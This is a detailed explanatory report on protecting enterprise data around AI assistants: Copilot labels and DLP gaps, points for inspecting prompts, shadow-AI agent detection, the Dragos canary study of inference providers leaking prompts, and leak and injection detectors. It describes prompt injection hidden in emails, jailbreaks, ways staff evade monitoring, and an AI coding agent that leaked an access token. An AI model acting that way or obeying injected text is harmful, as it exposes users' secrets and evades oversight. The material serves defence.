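A more detailed scan examines individual items, but Microsoft limits it to ten SharePoint sites and does not support it for OneDrive (staff members' own file storage). The scan counts an item as potentially overshared only if it has a link for external or anonymous users, so it would not flag the salary file, which has no such link. The file would add one to the site's count of items shared with everyone, and someone would have to notice that count and search the site to find the file.

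The surest fix is to remove the excess access, but this can also block people who need the data for their work. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to remove sharing links "sparingly" and lets them email the site owner instead, which helps only if the owner acts on the email. Administrators can also hide an entire site from Copilot, keep Copilot away from files with a certain label, or delete files that nobody has opened for at least three years. Hiding the site would quickly stop Copilot from revealing the salaries, but all 10,000 staff could still open the spreadsheet themselves.

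The next scan should show whether the fix worked. Microsoft describes an assessment as a snapshot, not a live feed. Only the default assessment repeats automatically. To get new results from a custom one, an administrator has to duplicate it and wait at least 48 hours. Those results expire after 30 days, and the administrator then has to duplicate the assessment again. If somebody reopens the salary folder the day after a scan, the company could be exposed for a week or more before a report shows it.

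The count can also fall without any reduction in exposure. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a post on Albert Hoitingh's blog Information security and compliance, warns that planned improvements to Purview's built-in information types will change which files its policies match. Files could drop off the list because a rule changed, even if their permissions stayed the same.

### What AI adds to the inventory

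An AI assistant copies data and creates new routes to it, and a list of file stores does not show these copies or routes. The inventory therefore also needs to record each AI application's grounding sources (the sites, mailboxes and databases it can search).

A vector database needs its own entry because it usually holds copies of the passages it indexes. If the owner restricts a salary file on Monday but the application last built its index on Sunday, the index still contains the salaries. Unless the application checks permissions on the original file each time someone asks a question, it can still reveal the salaries to people who have lost access until the next rebuild.

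Data used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the company's own examples, is harder to correct afterwards. A trained model has no list of who may see which data, and the company cannot reliably remove one record from it, so a scan has to find the sensitive records before training starts.

Agents also change effective permissions. Suppose only 12 people and an agent's service account can open a personnel file, but 3,000 staff can put questions to that agent. Unless the agent checks whether the person asking is allowed to see the file, it is in practice open to around 3,000 people, while an ordinary permission report lists only the 12 people and the service account. Data can also lose protection when connectors bring it in from outside systems. Microsoft says Copilot Chat does not recognise sensitivity labels or encryption on data that arrives through plugins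 and connectors, and gives its own reporting tool, Power BI, as an example of such a source.

Purview now covers many of these items. *Data Security Posture Management for AI* (anas_hadidi, 2026), a January post on Microsoft's Purview blog, lists Copilot, custom agents, applications built on Azure and ChatGPT Enterprise among the services Purview can monitor if the customer has the right licence. To see what staff do on other AI websites, the customer has to install a browser extension and register its devices. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), an earlier post on Hoitingh's blog, reports that Microsoft increased the number of agent types it can discover on staff computers from 3 to 60.

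IBM announced a competing product, Guardium Exposure Manager, in July 2026. According to Garg and Wight (2026) in *Manage AI data risk with IBM Guardium Exposure Manager*, it tracks sensitive data across databases, employees' devices, AI applications and agents, and keeps a record of the data's origin, the people who used it, any changes they made and the places they sent it. Such a history, called lineage, could be useful after a leak. If the sales assistant put a salary into a slide deck, an investigator should be able to use lineage to trace it back to the spreadsheet, which a permission scan of the deck would not reveal.

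It is hard to say which of the two works better. Purview has the advantage of running inside the system that stores the files, so it can change a permission or apply a label directly, and Microsoft publishes its limits in detail. IBM promises a wider view, but Garg and Wight, who work in marketing and sales, give no scan schedule, item limits or accuracy figures. They support the case for a wider view with IBM's 2026 breach study, which found incidents involving unapproved AI tools at 43% of organisations, more than double the share a year earlier. A scan of approved file stores would miss the copies that staff have put into those tools.

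### How a label restricts retrieval

A sensitivity label can control an assistant either by encrypting the file and setting usage rights for each reader, or just by marking the file so that another control acts on it.

According to Microsoft, Copilot can summarise an encrypted file only if the user has both the VIEW right, which allows reading, and the EXTRACT right, which allows copying text. If a label gives the sales manager VIEW but not EXTRACT on a contract, the manager can open it and Copilot can link to it, but Copilot will not summarise it. The default permission level for an encrypting label includes EXTRACT, so a company can mark a file "Highly Confidential" and still let Copilot summarise it.

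The second method is a DLP rule that tells Copilot not to process files with a given label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, stresses that this leaves users' own permissions unchanged. For example, an analyst who was added to a project group three years ago can still open the board papers, but Copilot will not summarise them. Encryption without the EXTRACT usage right applies outside Copilot too, but it also stops people from copying text for legitimate work. Bertram recommends it for a few files that no machine should read.

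When a rule excludes a file, Copilot tells the user that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Since autumn 2026, companies have been able to choose where the link in that message leads (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). But the file may still appear among the citations, and a title such as "Redundancies March" can reveal a lot by itself.

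The rules originally worked only for files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Copilot looked up the label using the file's web address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes a change that lets the Office program pass on the label itself, so the rules also cover files on a laptop. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June 2026 as the completion date. The rules still don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and a rule change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, according to Microsoft.

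In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested whether language models could enforce rules about who may see which data, and found that the models varied widely in how they handled unauthorised requests. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a system for a medical clinic in which a language model reads each document once and records its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it, with mental-health records restricted to doctors. Ordinary software then applies that label to every request. This design seems safer because no wording in a later prompt can change the software's decision. However, if the model labelled a document incorrectly, the software would make the same wrong decision every time until somebody corrected the label.

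### How a label passes to the output

A summary of a confidential contract is usually confidential too, so it should have the same label. Microsoft documents this for Copilot Cowork, its assistant for long tasks that span several applications. If Cowork writes a Word document from a source labeled "Confidential", the new document gets the same label, encryption and footer. When sources have different labels, the new document gets the one with the highest priority. A renewal proposal based on a confidential contract and a general price list would be labeled "Confidential".

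The user can replace that label with a lower one, and can remove it unless the company makes labels mandatory. Some sources have no label that Copilot can apply to new content. A label on a SharePoint site or a Teams workspace does not carry over to the items inside it, and Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams chats. If staff discuss a takeover in a chat labelled "Confidential", a document that Copilot writes from that chat starts without a label.

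Shared channels have a more serious gap. The Channel Agent in Teams answers questions in front of everyone in a channel, but Microsoft says the agent checks only the permissions of the person asking. It can therefore summarise a file for people who are not allowed to open it. DLP rules cannot stop it from summarising labelled files either. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent off.

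Companies that build their own agents have to make these decisions themselves. Microsoft warns in its developer guidance that without an explicit requirement, each team will choose its own rule for labelling outputs, and the results will be inconsistent.

### What was still missing after the November 2026 conference

At its Ignite conference on 17–20 November 2026, Microsoft announced fixes for two of the largest gaps in Purview. Neither was available when the conference ended.

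The first gap is that DLP checks the text a user types into a Copilot prompt but not the contents of files uploaded with it. Information security and compliance noted after the conference that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until a promised preview, and that most of the new features would enter preview in January 2027. Until files are scanned, an employee whose question is blocked for containing a customer's bank details can attach a file containing the same details. This weakens posture management as well as runtime protection because it offers a way around a label.

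The second gap is unlabelled files. A rule that looks for labels doesn't protect a file without one, such as the salary spreadsheet. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep a file out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified its content as sensitive, even if the file had no label. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. The control would help with the 18,000 sensitive files that the example company's scan found, but the 2,000 it missed would stay available to Cowork because the control relies on the same classification.

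Companies can also label the files automatically. Purview can now label up to 500,000 files a day for each customer and run trial simulations on up to 20 million, according to Information security and compliance. Accuracy is now a bigger obstacle than speed. The company could label all 18,950 flagged files in less than a day, but that would include the 950 harmless ones, and Copilot would then refuse to summarise some ordinary documents.

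### When the label is right and the enforcement fails

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential, despite DLP rules to block Copilot from processing them. A fault in Microsoft's code let it read these messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, which attributes the problem to a "code issue".

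Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February and, according to the technology news site The Stack, had begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault. The advisory described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which did not sound like a failure of data protection, and it got little attention until BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported it two weeks later. On 19 February the fix had still not reached all affected systems. It is unclear whether the fault began on 21 January or earlier.

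Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to The Stack, saying that Copilot could return content from confidential emails the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, the fault did much less damage than oversharing would have, because people saw summaries of their own messages. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations.

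A posture scan that examined only the settings would have missed this fault for the whole period, because the labels were correct and the rule was in place. Microsoft said that its "data protection policies remained intact". Tighter permissions would not have helped either, since people need access to their own sent mail.

A company can detect this kind of failure only by testing the result. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a simple test in which a user sends a message about an invented "Project Bunny" with a confidential label, then asks Copilot about the project. After the fix, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An automated daily version of this test would probably have caught the fault well before the advisory, but only if it searched the right folder. The fault does not seem to have affected messages outside Sent Items and Drafts, so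 a company that put its test message only in an inbox would have seen the rule working normally.

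## Where can prompts and outputs be inspected, and what does each place miss?

A company can inspect a request to a language model on the employee's device, on its network, inside the application or at the model provider. Each place exposes a different part of the prompt, and many requests bypass most of them. The sales manager's question about a customer's renewal could pass six inspection points. If the manager typed the same question into a chatbot on a personal phone, only the provider could check it.

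### From the browser to the provider

A browser extension reads what the user types before the browser encrypts it. It can warn the user, mask an account number or stop the browser from sending the message. Simple pattern checks cause no noticeable delay. But the vendor has to know where each AI site puts its text box, and a site redesign can stop the extension from working, without any warning, until the next update. The extension also doesn't cover desktop programs or browsers that don't have it installed. With the company's own assistant, it reads only the manager's two lines and none of the grounding data.

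Endpoint software runs on the laptop, so it covers every browser and program there. It can record which programs run, which files they open and which services they contact, and some products can also stop a program or block an upload. It often cannot read what a program sends, because the program encrypts the data first. A security team may learn that a coding agent sent several pages to a model provider, but not whether they contained a password. Someone has to test the software with each operating system update, and it covers only computers the company manages.

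A network proxy sits between the company's devices and the internet. Without decryption, it shows only which service a laptop is contacting and how much data passes. To read prompts, the proxy presents its own certificate to the laptop, decrypts the request, checks it and re-encrypts it for the provider. The laptop accepts this only if the company has configured it to trust that certificate. Some programs accept only the provider's own certificate, so the company has to block them or let their traffic through unread. Decryption usually adds only milliseconds, but the proxy needs enough capacity for all the company's web traffic, and someone has to maintain the list of exceptions.

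Code inside the application has the most context, including the user's identity, the source of each retrieved passage and the details of every tool call. Before the assistant emails the customer, the code can compare the address with the customer record and refuse to attach a salary file. A company can add such checks only to applications it builds or to products that allow custom checks. Each development team has to write and maintain them, and a team short of time may leave them out.

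An AI gateway avoids much of that repeated work. It sits between applications and model providers, receives the complete prompt and output from every application that uses it, and can mask, block or log them under one set of rules. But the prompt arrives as a single block of text, so unless the application sends extra details, the gateway cannot identify the user or the parts written by an outsider. Developers can bypass it by calling a provider directly with their own API key. If the gateway fails, every application behind it stops, unless the company lets requests through unchecked. An attacker who breaks into it may find the keys and logs of every application.

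Outputs are slower to check than prompts because models generate them gradually. A 300-word answer at 50 words a second takes six seconds, and most applications display it as it arrives. If the gateway waits for the complete text, the user sees nothing until then. Checking 20 words at a time shortens the wait, but the screen may already show three names and salaries before a detector recognises a payroll table.

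The provider's filter can inspect the complete prompt and output, including those from personal phones, and can block the answer. Providers mostly design these filters to enforce their own rules, for example against requests for malware. The filter has no record of which files a company considers confidential, and the customer can usually adjust very little. The customer doesn't have to maintain the filter, but the data has already left the company by the time the filter runs.

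| Place | What it can read | Can it block? | What it misses | Delay and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Text and files that users enter on AI websites | Yes | Other browsers, desktop programs, grounding data | Little delay; updates when sites change |
| Endpoint software | Programs, files and connections on a laptop | Some products only record | Encrypted content, unmanaged devices | Little delay; tests with each system update |
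| Network proxy | Web traffic that it can decrypt | Yes | Devices elsewhere, programs that reject its certificate, models running locally | Milliseconds; certificates and exceptions |
| Application code | User, sources, prompt, output and tool calls | Yes | Every other application | Depends on the check; each team maintains its own |
| AI gateway | Complete prompts and outputs | Yes | Direct calls to providers, and often the user and sources | Milliseconds to seconds; one shared system |
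| Provider's filter | Complete prompts and outputs | Yes, under the provider's rules | The customer's permissions and confidential topics | Part of the response time; no upkeep |

If the company builds its own assistant, the application code is probably the best place to start, because only a check there can link a tool call to the person who asked for it. The company has no application code or gateway to add checks to for tools that staff choose themselves, so it relies on checks in the browser, on the laptop and on the network.

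### Requests that bypass the company's controls

Company accounts and personal accounts on a chatbot often share the same web address, so blocking the address stops both. Some providers let a proxy add a marker that limits access to the company's accounts, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add it. A phone on a mobile network bypasses the proxy, so an employee can photograph a spreadsheet on a locked-down laptop and ask a chatbot on the phone to summarise it without any of the company's controls recording this.

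Encrypted traffic can also hide its destination. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that a connection to a model may go through a content delivery network shared by unrelated websites, or through a relay with a harmless-looking name. Many programs let users switch relays by changing one setting. A model that runs on the user's laptop creates no outside traffic.

Staff often have reasons not to disclose this use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People may under-report rule-breaking even in a survey, so the 44% figure could be too low. A ban may achieve little if the company cannot detect violations. Canale and Soulis also cite a model of workplace AI governance in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as the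 baseline policy.

### Finding agents on laptops

Agents that run on laptops are harder to find than chatbots. They act with their user's permissions, and their requests go straight to a model's API instead of through a web page that a browser extension could read. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server linking a model to tools or data. Developers adopt these tools early, so the figure for a sales department is probably much lower.

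Canale and Soulis argue that agents also cause unapproved software to multiply, because an agent can write scripts and install further tools, some of which are agents themselves. In their model, the number of tools grows exponentially once they reproduce faster than the organisation retires them. For example, if every ten tools led to three new ones a month and the company retired two, the total would grow by 10% a month and double in about seven months. Nobody has measured these rates in a real company, so the model supports looking for agents early but does not predict how many there will be.

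One taxonomy sorts agents into nine classes and the traces they leave on a computer into six layers. The agents range from commercial coding assistants to homemade scripts of a few dozen lines. A script has no installer, so it does not appear in an inventory of installed products. A security team can find it only while it runs, or through its network connections and configuration.

A rule that flags any program that contacts a remote service and runs commands will also flag ordinary developer tools, such as npm when it downloads and installs packages. Canale and Soulis point out that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Because the two can't be separated by their pattern of processes and connections alone, the detector also has to identify the service at the other end.

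Their open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, does this once an hour. It compares a laptop's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for model services, and checks whether the program that opened a connection has also started a command shell. It then combines this with other evidence:

- AI tools installed on the laptop, using signatures for 39 of them
- settings that direct a program to a particular model service
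- files that list MCP servers
- Windows records of programs that have run before.

When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it. It does not read prompts or block anything.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating each test five times. The program found every agent in most of the runs and flagged none of the harmless twins, all of which were flagged by two simple behavioural rules. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so hourly scans would barely affect a laptop.

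The detector's main weakness is timing. When a program contacts a service by name, Windows looks up a numeric address and keeps a record of the pair, which lasted between one and five minutes in the tests. If the address belongs to a shared delivery network, it does not identify the service on its own, so the detector can attribute the connection only while Windows still has the record. About one scan in three found an agent that worked intermittently. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent at least once. But an agent used once for ten minutes has only about a one-in-six chance of running when an hourly scan starts.

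The detector also misses relays that are not in its catalogue and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Its main rule doesn't catch agents that edit files without starting a shell, although other evidence may reveal them.

The argument about twins is convincing because it doesn't depend on sample size. The detection results are much weaker evidence, since the people who built the detector also built the test agents, and Canale and Soulis themselves say the test is too small to rank detectors. The test also cannot rule out a low false alarm rate. Across 10,000 laptops scanned eight times a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce 80 false alarms daily.

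### Two million prompts with fake secrets

None of these controls shows a company what happens to a prompt after the provider receives it. Customers usually have to rely on promises such as zero data retention, under which a provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after answering. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens in practice by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the findings on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

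Many of these services involve more than two companies. A router accepts requests through one API and forwards them to inference providers, which run the models on their own machines. A provider may forward the requests again. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study*, a post for the security vendor GitGuardian, that the Dragos team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model and that several hundred ran through systems nobody could identify.

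The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a test in which each prompt carried unique fake secrets, including web links and keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. These secrets are canary tokens, and any use of one reveals that somebody has obtained it. The researchers found at least three breached inference providers, none of which knew about the breach until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

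In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. Within hours, the attacker was using some of the keys to list storage, search for more credentials and try to add users, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS in all. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos thinks the attacker almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the provider handled them alongside the test prompts.

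The other two breaches included requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Even a provider that honors the flag has to hold the prompt in memory while the model answers, and an attacker can copy it then.

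Some people obtained prompts without breaking in, by becoming sellers on a marketplace for model access that sends each request to the cheapest seller. They offered low prices, turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. McDaniel writes that no person seemed to be involved in testing the stolen secrets, which may be true of the AWS keys but is clearly not true of this seller. One of the keys the seller tried had been sent to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

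Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity runs on stolen keys. A customer looking for a low price could therefore be sending confidential text through another victim's account.

### The links that an AI lab opened

A Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so these settings gave no visible protection. The same thing happened when the prompts went through US companies that resell the lab's models. Separately, a large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

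Dragos did not name the lab, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). Two days earlier, MiniMax had published an explanation saying that its security monitoring had taken links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. The company disabled this on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links, and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

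MiniMax admitted only to collecting and opening links, although The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) describes this as admitting a data breach. Automatic scanning could explain much of what Dragos saw, but a scanner that looks for dangerous links would normally check them quickly. The Korean news site Wikitree reports that test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the request (송, 2026, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*).

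MiniMax did not comment on two other findings. After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories that the test prompts had mentioned. Also, 24 days after one request, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and The Hacker News concludes that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. That may be right, but a log of links would also have been enough, because an employee investigating Dragos's report could have searched MiniMax's security log for those eight characters. Either way, someone had kept part of the request for more than three weeks.

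### What a canary token can and cannot prove

A canary token works as evidence because the sender uses it only once. Suppose Dragos creates an AWS key too long to guess and sends it in one prompt to one provider at noon. If a stranger tries to log in with it at two o'clock, the key almost certainly leaked from that prompt. Someone could instead have stolen Dragos's own list of keys, but the thief would have had keys for every provider, not just the ones sent during a few short periods.

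A single token identifies the request but does not show which company on the route leaked it, so investigators have to compare routes. If tokens sent to provider X through two different routers leak, while tokens sent through the same routers to provider Y do not, provider X is the likely source. Undisclosed forwarding makes this less certain, because both routes to X may pass through another company that the investigators don't know about.

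An unused token is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's requests and tests one in ten of the keys in them. Each token then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the thief. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes would average 1,000 per route, which gives Dragos a 63% chance of at least one alarm. It would miss anyone who read the prompts but never used the keys. Its count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum for the services it tested.

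The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of token. No legitimate program would log in with an AWS key found in somebody else's prompt, so a login is strong evidence of theft. A visit to a link is weaker evidence because it could come from a thief, a security scanner or a search tool that opens addresses to help answer the question. A visit shows that something processed the link, and a visit weeks later shows that something stored it, but neither shows why.

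### How the router and the providers responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter, a large router service, said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run its own continuous tests and is checking whether providers forward requests elsewhere. It will require validation before it restores an endpoint's zero-retention status.

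OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed. As Cornelißen notes, neither company has said whether they are the same three that Dragos found breached. Three providers have published their own accounts, which Cornelißen summarises:

- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had published an access token by mistake while working on public code. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. Most of the affected requests date from four days in June and July.
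- **Phala** said that an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protection, and could read requests as the server processed them. This affected requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November.
- **Novita** said that a routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them.

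The Together AI leak came from stored text, so a working zero-retention setting could have prevented it. The company has since made that setting the default for new accounts. It would not have stopped the attacker at Phala, who read prompts while they were being processed. Even customers who deliberately chose Novita could not have known where their requests went next.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax, according to The News International. It told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of the models as exposed.

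### Reducing exposure beyond the first company

A customer's settings and contract bind the company that receives its request directly, but that company may pass the request on to others. The customer then depends on agreements between those companies and on how well each one protects its systems. The main options are to send less data, use fewer companies, or run the model where outsiders cannot read the prompts and outputs.

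Redaction reduces how much sensitive data leaves the company. Before the sales manager's prompt is sent, software can replace the customer's name with "CUSTOMER_1" and the account number with "ACCOUNT_1", keeping the real values in a table on the company's own server. The model drafts a reply with the placeholders, and the software puts the real values back before the manager reads it. If the model requests a tool call, such as sending an email, the application has to restore the values there too, or the email will be addressed to a placeholder.

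This works best for passwords and API keys, which often have a recognisable format and which the model rarely needs. McDaniel recommends blocking them on the laptop. GitGuardian sells a product that does this, but the advice follows from Dragos's results, because a thief cannot test a key that never left the laptop. Names and business secrets are harder. A detector with 63% recall, like the small OpenAI model in the previous section, would leave 37 of every 100 personal details in place. A phrase such as "our largest dairy customer in Denmark" may still identify the company after its name is removed. The model also cannot calculate a discount from a price the software has hidden.

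Buying directly from the company that runs the model reduces the number of companies that read the prompt. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available from an outside service, although the provider can still suffer a breach or share data. Customers who need a router can choose the providers behind it and avoid reseller marketplaces. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data, but customers can exclude them and restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints. Opting out of training does not stop a provider from keeping prompts. Dragos advises customers to check that these settings change where requests go.

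Contract terms can forbid forwarding, require a list of every company that handles the data and let the customer test with canary tokens. They can also require prompt notice of a breach, but the three providers in Dragos's study did not know they had been breached, so this would not have helped their customers. A contract mainly gives the customer a claim for damages and some influence before signing, though a small customer of a large provider may have neither.

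The example company could plant its own tokens regardless of its contract terms. Putting a fake key in one of every 1,000 prompts would mean 200 a day, preferably in dummy requests so that the keys do not confuse real answers. If anyone tried to use one, the company would know to investigate the route that key was sent along and replace the real secrets sent the same way.

Confidential computing aims to hide the prompt from the provider's staff and from attackers on its servers. The model runs in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software inside it. The customer's program checks the signature and measurement, encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can read it, and then sends it. If the prompt is decrypted earlier, at the provider's entry point, an attacker there can still copy everything, as in the largest breach Dragos found. The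 customer also has to trust the hardware and the measured software, which could still log prompts.

Self-hosting keeps the prompt within the company, provided that the model runs there. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, also has a cloud mode that runs them elsewhere. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, according to the anoni.net article, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. A machine of that size might be enough for a payroll team, but it would struggle to handle the example company's seven prompts a second. The company would also have to secure the server and its logs, which would contain the same prompts it was trying to protect.

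## How do detectors recognise a leak or an attack?

At each of these inspection points, a detector reads text, or another record of the application's activity, and computes a score. Ordinary software then compares the score with a limit and acts on the result. Detectors range from a one-line search pattern to a language model with 120 billion parameters, and most products combine several.

| Family | What it reads | How it works | What it returns | How to update it |
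|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Text | Matches a format, then checks digits and nearby words | Type, position and score | Edit the rule |
| Small trained classifier | Text, often a page at a time | Runs a small network once | A score for the text or a label for each word | Retrain on new examples |
| Language model as judge | Text and a written policy | Reasons about whether the text breaks the policy | A verdict and an explanation | Rewrite the policy |
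| Probe | Numbers inside the model that is answering | Adds them up with learned weights, or runs a tiny network | A score at every word fragment | Retrain on new examples or for a new model |
| Conversation check | Everything said so far | Gives a classifier, judge or probe the earlier turns too | A score for the whole exchange | Update the detector inside it |
| Behaviour model | Records of activity | Compares activity with a baseline | How unusual the activity is | Relearn the baseline |

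### Leaks, injections and harmful content

Vendors often sell the detection of sensitive data, prompt injections and requests for harmful content as one product, but these are three different tasks. In the sales manager's request, the pasted bank details are sensitive data, and the hidden line in the customer's email is a prompt injection. Asking for help writing malware would be a request for harmful content. A text can have any one of these problems without the others. The bank details contain no instructions, the hidden line contains nothing confidential, and someone who openly asks for malware is not trying to override the model's instructions.

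A detector built for one task can do very badly at another. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, had an F1 score of about 0.06 on a prompt injection test. Meta's injection detector, Prompt Guard 2, flagged 96% of the harmless tasks in a benchmark about harmful agents. The paper promotes a rival classifier, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but one would expect a detector to do poorly outside the task it was trained for.

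Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial product with separate filters for harmful content, for prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety training), for sensitive data and for malicious links. Microsoft's Prompt Shields check a user's own text for attempts to change the rules, and separately check documents and tool responses for instructions from outsiders. For the example company's assistant, the document check probably matters more, because staff have little reason to attack the assistant.

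Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) distinguishes between prompts that contain personal data and prompts that request it. Someone who types their own address to find a nearby shop is disclosing personal data, while someone who types "Tell me Jane Doe's address and date of birth" discloses little but is trying to obtain more. A company can then let its personnel department request personal data while blocking engineers from doing so.

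### Scores, thresholds and actions

A detector usually gives a text *x* a score *s(x)*, often between 0 and 1, and acts if the score passes a threshold. In a typical example from *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resist injection, Prompt Guard 2 gives each tool response a safety score. If the score is below 0.5, software replaces the entire response with a notice that it has omitted the data. At the example company, this would remove the customer's whole email from the prompt along with the hidden line. If the detector was wrong, the assistant would draft a reply without seeing the customer's question.

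Software can allow a text, warn the user, redact part of it, block it, or report it to the security team. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes a choice between blocking a request that contains personal data and masking only the data, in both prompts and outputs. Masking requires a detector that returns the position of each item. Prompt Guard 2 returns one result for a whole passage, so software cannot use it to cut out a single sentence.

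Most cloud filters can also report without blocking. AWS calls this "Detect (no action)", Google calls it "Inspect only" and Microsoft calls it "annotate". Microsoft's filter returns separate values for whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the request, so a log can show an attack that the filter detected but did not block. Google recommends starting in this mode to learn how much legitimate traffic a setting would block.

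Moving the threshold trades missed cases for false alarms. Suppose 20 of the example company's 200,000 daily prompts contain an accidental disclosure, and a detector gives these invented results:

| Act if the score is above | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 3 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 8 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 removes 99% of the false alarms but lets seven more leaks through. The right setting depends on whether the detector warns users or blocks their prompts. Four thousand mistaken warnings a day among 10,000 staff is about one per person every two and a half days, which people might tolerate if they can dismiss a warning with a click. Blocking 4,000 legitimate prompts a day would probably drive many staff to personal chatbots. The company could warn above 0.5 and block only above 0.95.

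Developers often set a detector's threshold by deciding what rate of false alarms they can accept. For most of its tests, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the language model developer Reflection AI, allowed false alarms on up to 5% of harmless examples, but chose difficult ones. Because the examples differ, the two percentages are a poor guide to which detector would interrupt more ordinary users.

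Administrators can misread the names of settings. In Model Armor, "High" means that the filter acts only on high-confidence detections, so it blocks the least, while "Low and above" blocks the most. For prompt injection, Google suggests in its table of settings that "Low and above" may be suitable, but recommends in its best practices starting with "High" or "Medium and above".

### Pattern rules

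Many secrets have a fixed format. One common type of AWS access key, for example, consists of the letters AKIA followed by 16 more characters. A rule can find such a key in a long prompt in well under a millisecond and will rarely mistake anything else for one.

For other formats, detectors need checksums and nearby words, which posture scans also use. In software from PDF Tools, a document software company, a failed checksum can either rule out a match or just lower its score.

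Microsoft publishes a rule for detecting US bank routing numbers, which have nine digits. The first two must fall between 00 and 12, 21 and 32, or 61 and 72, or be 80, which allows 38 of the 100 possible pairs. The number must also pass a checksum. Nearly 4% of random nine-digit numbers would meet both conditions, so the rule also uses phrases such as "aba number" as supporting evidence.

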